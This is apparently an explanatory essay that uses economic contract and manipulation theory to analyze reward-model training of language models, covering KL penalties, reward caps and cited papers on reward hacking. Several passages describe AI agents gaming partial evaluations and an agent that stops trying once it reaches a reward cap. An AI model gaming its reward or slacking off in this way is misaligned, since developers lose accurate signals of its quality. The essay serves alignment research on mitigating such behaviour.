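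Removing the incentive means setting s to zero, which leaves the reference policy unchanged. This sacrifices less performance when the reference policy is already good. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that people will do some work for a fixed wage because they enjoy it up to a point. For a language model, the counterpart is what it has learned from pretraining and from imitating good answers.

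Capping the reward also makes weak incentives safe again. If rewards span a range R and the incentive has strength s, the tilting formula changes each answer's probability by at most a factor of e^(s·R). With a range of 1 and a strength of 0.1, the probability of any answer rises by at most 11 percent. With a range of 1,000, the same strength allows a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is effectively no protection. The incentive therefore has to be weaker when the cap allows a wider range of rewards.

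Economists have found a drawback to caps. Gibbons explains that when a yearly bonus has a ceiling or a quota, a worker's incentive changes from day to day with the total so far, and he cites several studies that found such effects. A worker who has reached the ceiling has no reason to do more. A cap on the score of each answer avoids this problem, but an agent with a cap on its total reward for a long task might stop trying once it reached the cap.

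Another option is to change the cost of effort by using a chi-squared penalty. If the reward has finite variance, doubling the gain in average reward then requires at least four times the divergence, which restores the rising cost that the economists assume.

### Underusing data that people can manipulate

Another line of economic research recommends moderation for a different reason. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study decisions based on data that people manipulate, such as a firm setting prices from customers' browsing histories. The more a decision depends on the data, the more people manipulate it and the less informative it becomes. Frankel and Kartik conclude that decision-makers should commit to using the data less than seems justified.

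Here is a simplified example. A lender wants to estimate how reliable applicants are, and reliability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The estimate is s times an applicant's score. Applicants inflate their scores in proportion to s, but some are better at it than others, which adds independent noise with a variance of s². The mean squared error of the estimate is then

(1 − s)² + s⁴

Ignoring the score gives an error of 1, and so does taking it at face value. A lender that keeps refitting its formula to the latest data settles on a weight of s = 0.68, with an error of 0.318. If the lender commits to s = 0.59 instead, the error falls to 0.289. At 0.68 the formula fits the current data as well as possible, so a slightly lower weight barely worsens the fit, but it reduces manipulation and makes the scores more informative.

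Frankel and Kartik's slides, *Improving Information*, describe the outcome of refitting as a fixed point and show that the best policy is flatter, meaning less sensitive to the data. This policy is hard to commit to because once applicants have responded to the lower weight, the lender could do better in the short run by raising it again.

Developers refit in a similar way when they retrain a reward model on the policy's latest answers. By analogy, they should train the policy less hard against the new reward model than its accuracy on those answers seems to justify. The analogy is loose because the lender only wants an accurate estimate, while developers want to change the policy's behavior. The example also assumes that manipulation fades as s approaches zero, but heavy-tailed errors can prevent this.

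### Researchers who apply the economics to AI

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to AI rewards. Its example is a self-driving car, whose designers can easily reward speed but find it hard to reward cooperation with other drivers. The paper suggests that designers may have to reward speed less than they otherwise would, and that they should sometimes leave out an easily measured goal altogether. The KL penalty is blunter than this, since a larger β weakens the incentive for every part of the reward at once.

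Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out that a worker paid for each box moved will still walk around a vase in the way, because laws and social norms fill the gaps in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. They conclude that AI systems will need a way to draw on these norms. The economists' advice partly relies on them too, because a fixed wage works only if the worker does something sensible without a bonus. A reference policy trained on human text may supply some of these norms, but only as far as it imitates people well.

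Economists also discuss a solution that strengthens the incentive instead. An owner can sell the firm to the worker, who then earns all the profits. For an AI system that tags photographs, the counterpart would be a reward that also reflects broader results, such as the network's growth or bad publicity. This improves the direction of the incentive, but profits and publicity are imperfect measures too, and they may have heavier tails than a reward model's scores.

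*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) goes further and argues that reward hacking is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers only some aspects of quality. In the paper's model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among these aspects, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by the designers' true goals. In a simple case, there are two equally valuable aspects, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only one, which it weights at its true value. If the evaluation drives half of the agent's behavior, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the covered aspect instead of the ideal 50, and 5 percent of the achievable value is lost. If the evaluation drives nine-tenths, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is 23 percent.

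In this example, a weaker incentive always helps, and removing it entirely gives the ideal result. This follows from assuming that the agent would pursue the designers' goals without being evaluated. Developers train a model on a reward because it doesn't yet do what they want, so the example doesn't show how strong the incentive should be.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools, because tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one aspect of quality, 10 tools have 55 aspects and 100 tools have 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of the aspects in the smaller system and 10 percent in the larger one. They conclude that hacking becomes more severe as coverage falls. That doesn't follow from the count alone, because many of the uncovered interactions may hardly matter.

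*Alignment as equilibrium design*, a forum post, takes a different idea from economics. It uses Gary Becker's model of the rational offender to study how incentives and correction could align AI systems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that some researchers want to limit optimization pressure on models' written reasoning, so that people can still use it to see what a model is doing. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to leave some measurable things out of the pay formula. But the model still earns reward for its final answers, and as with the teachers, rewarding one part of the work can change the part that earns nothing.
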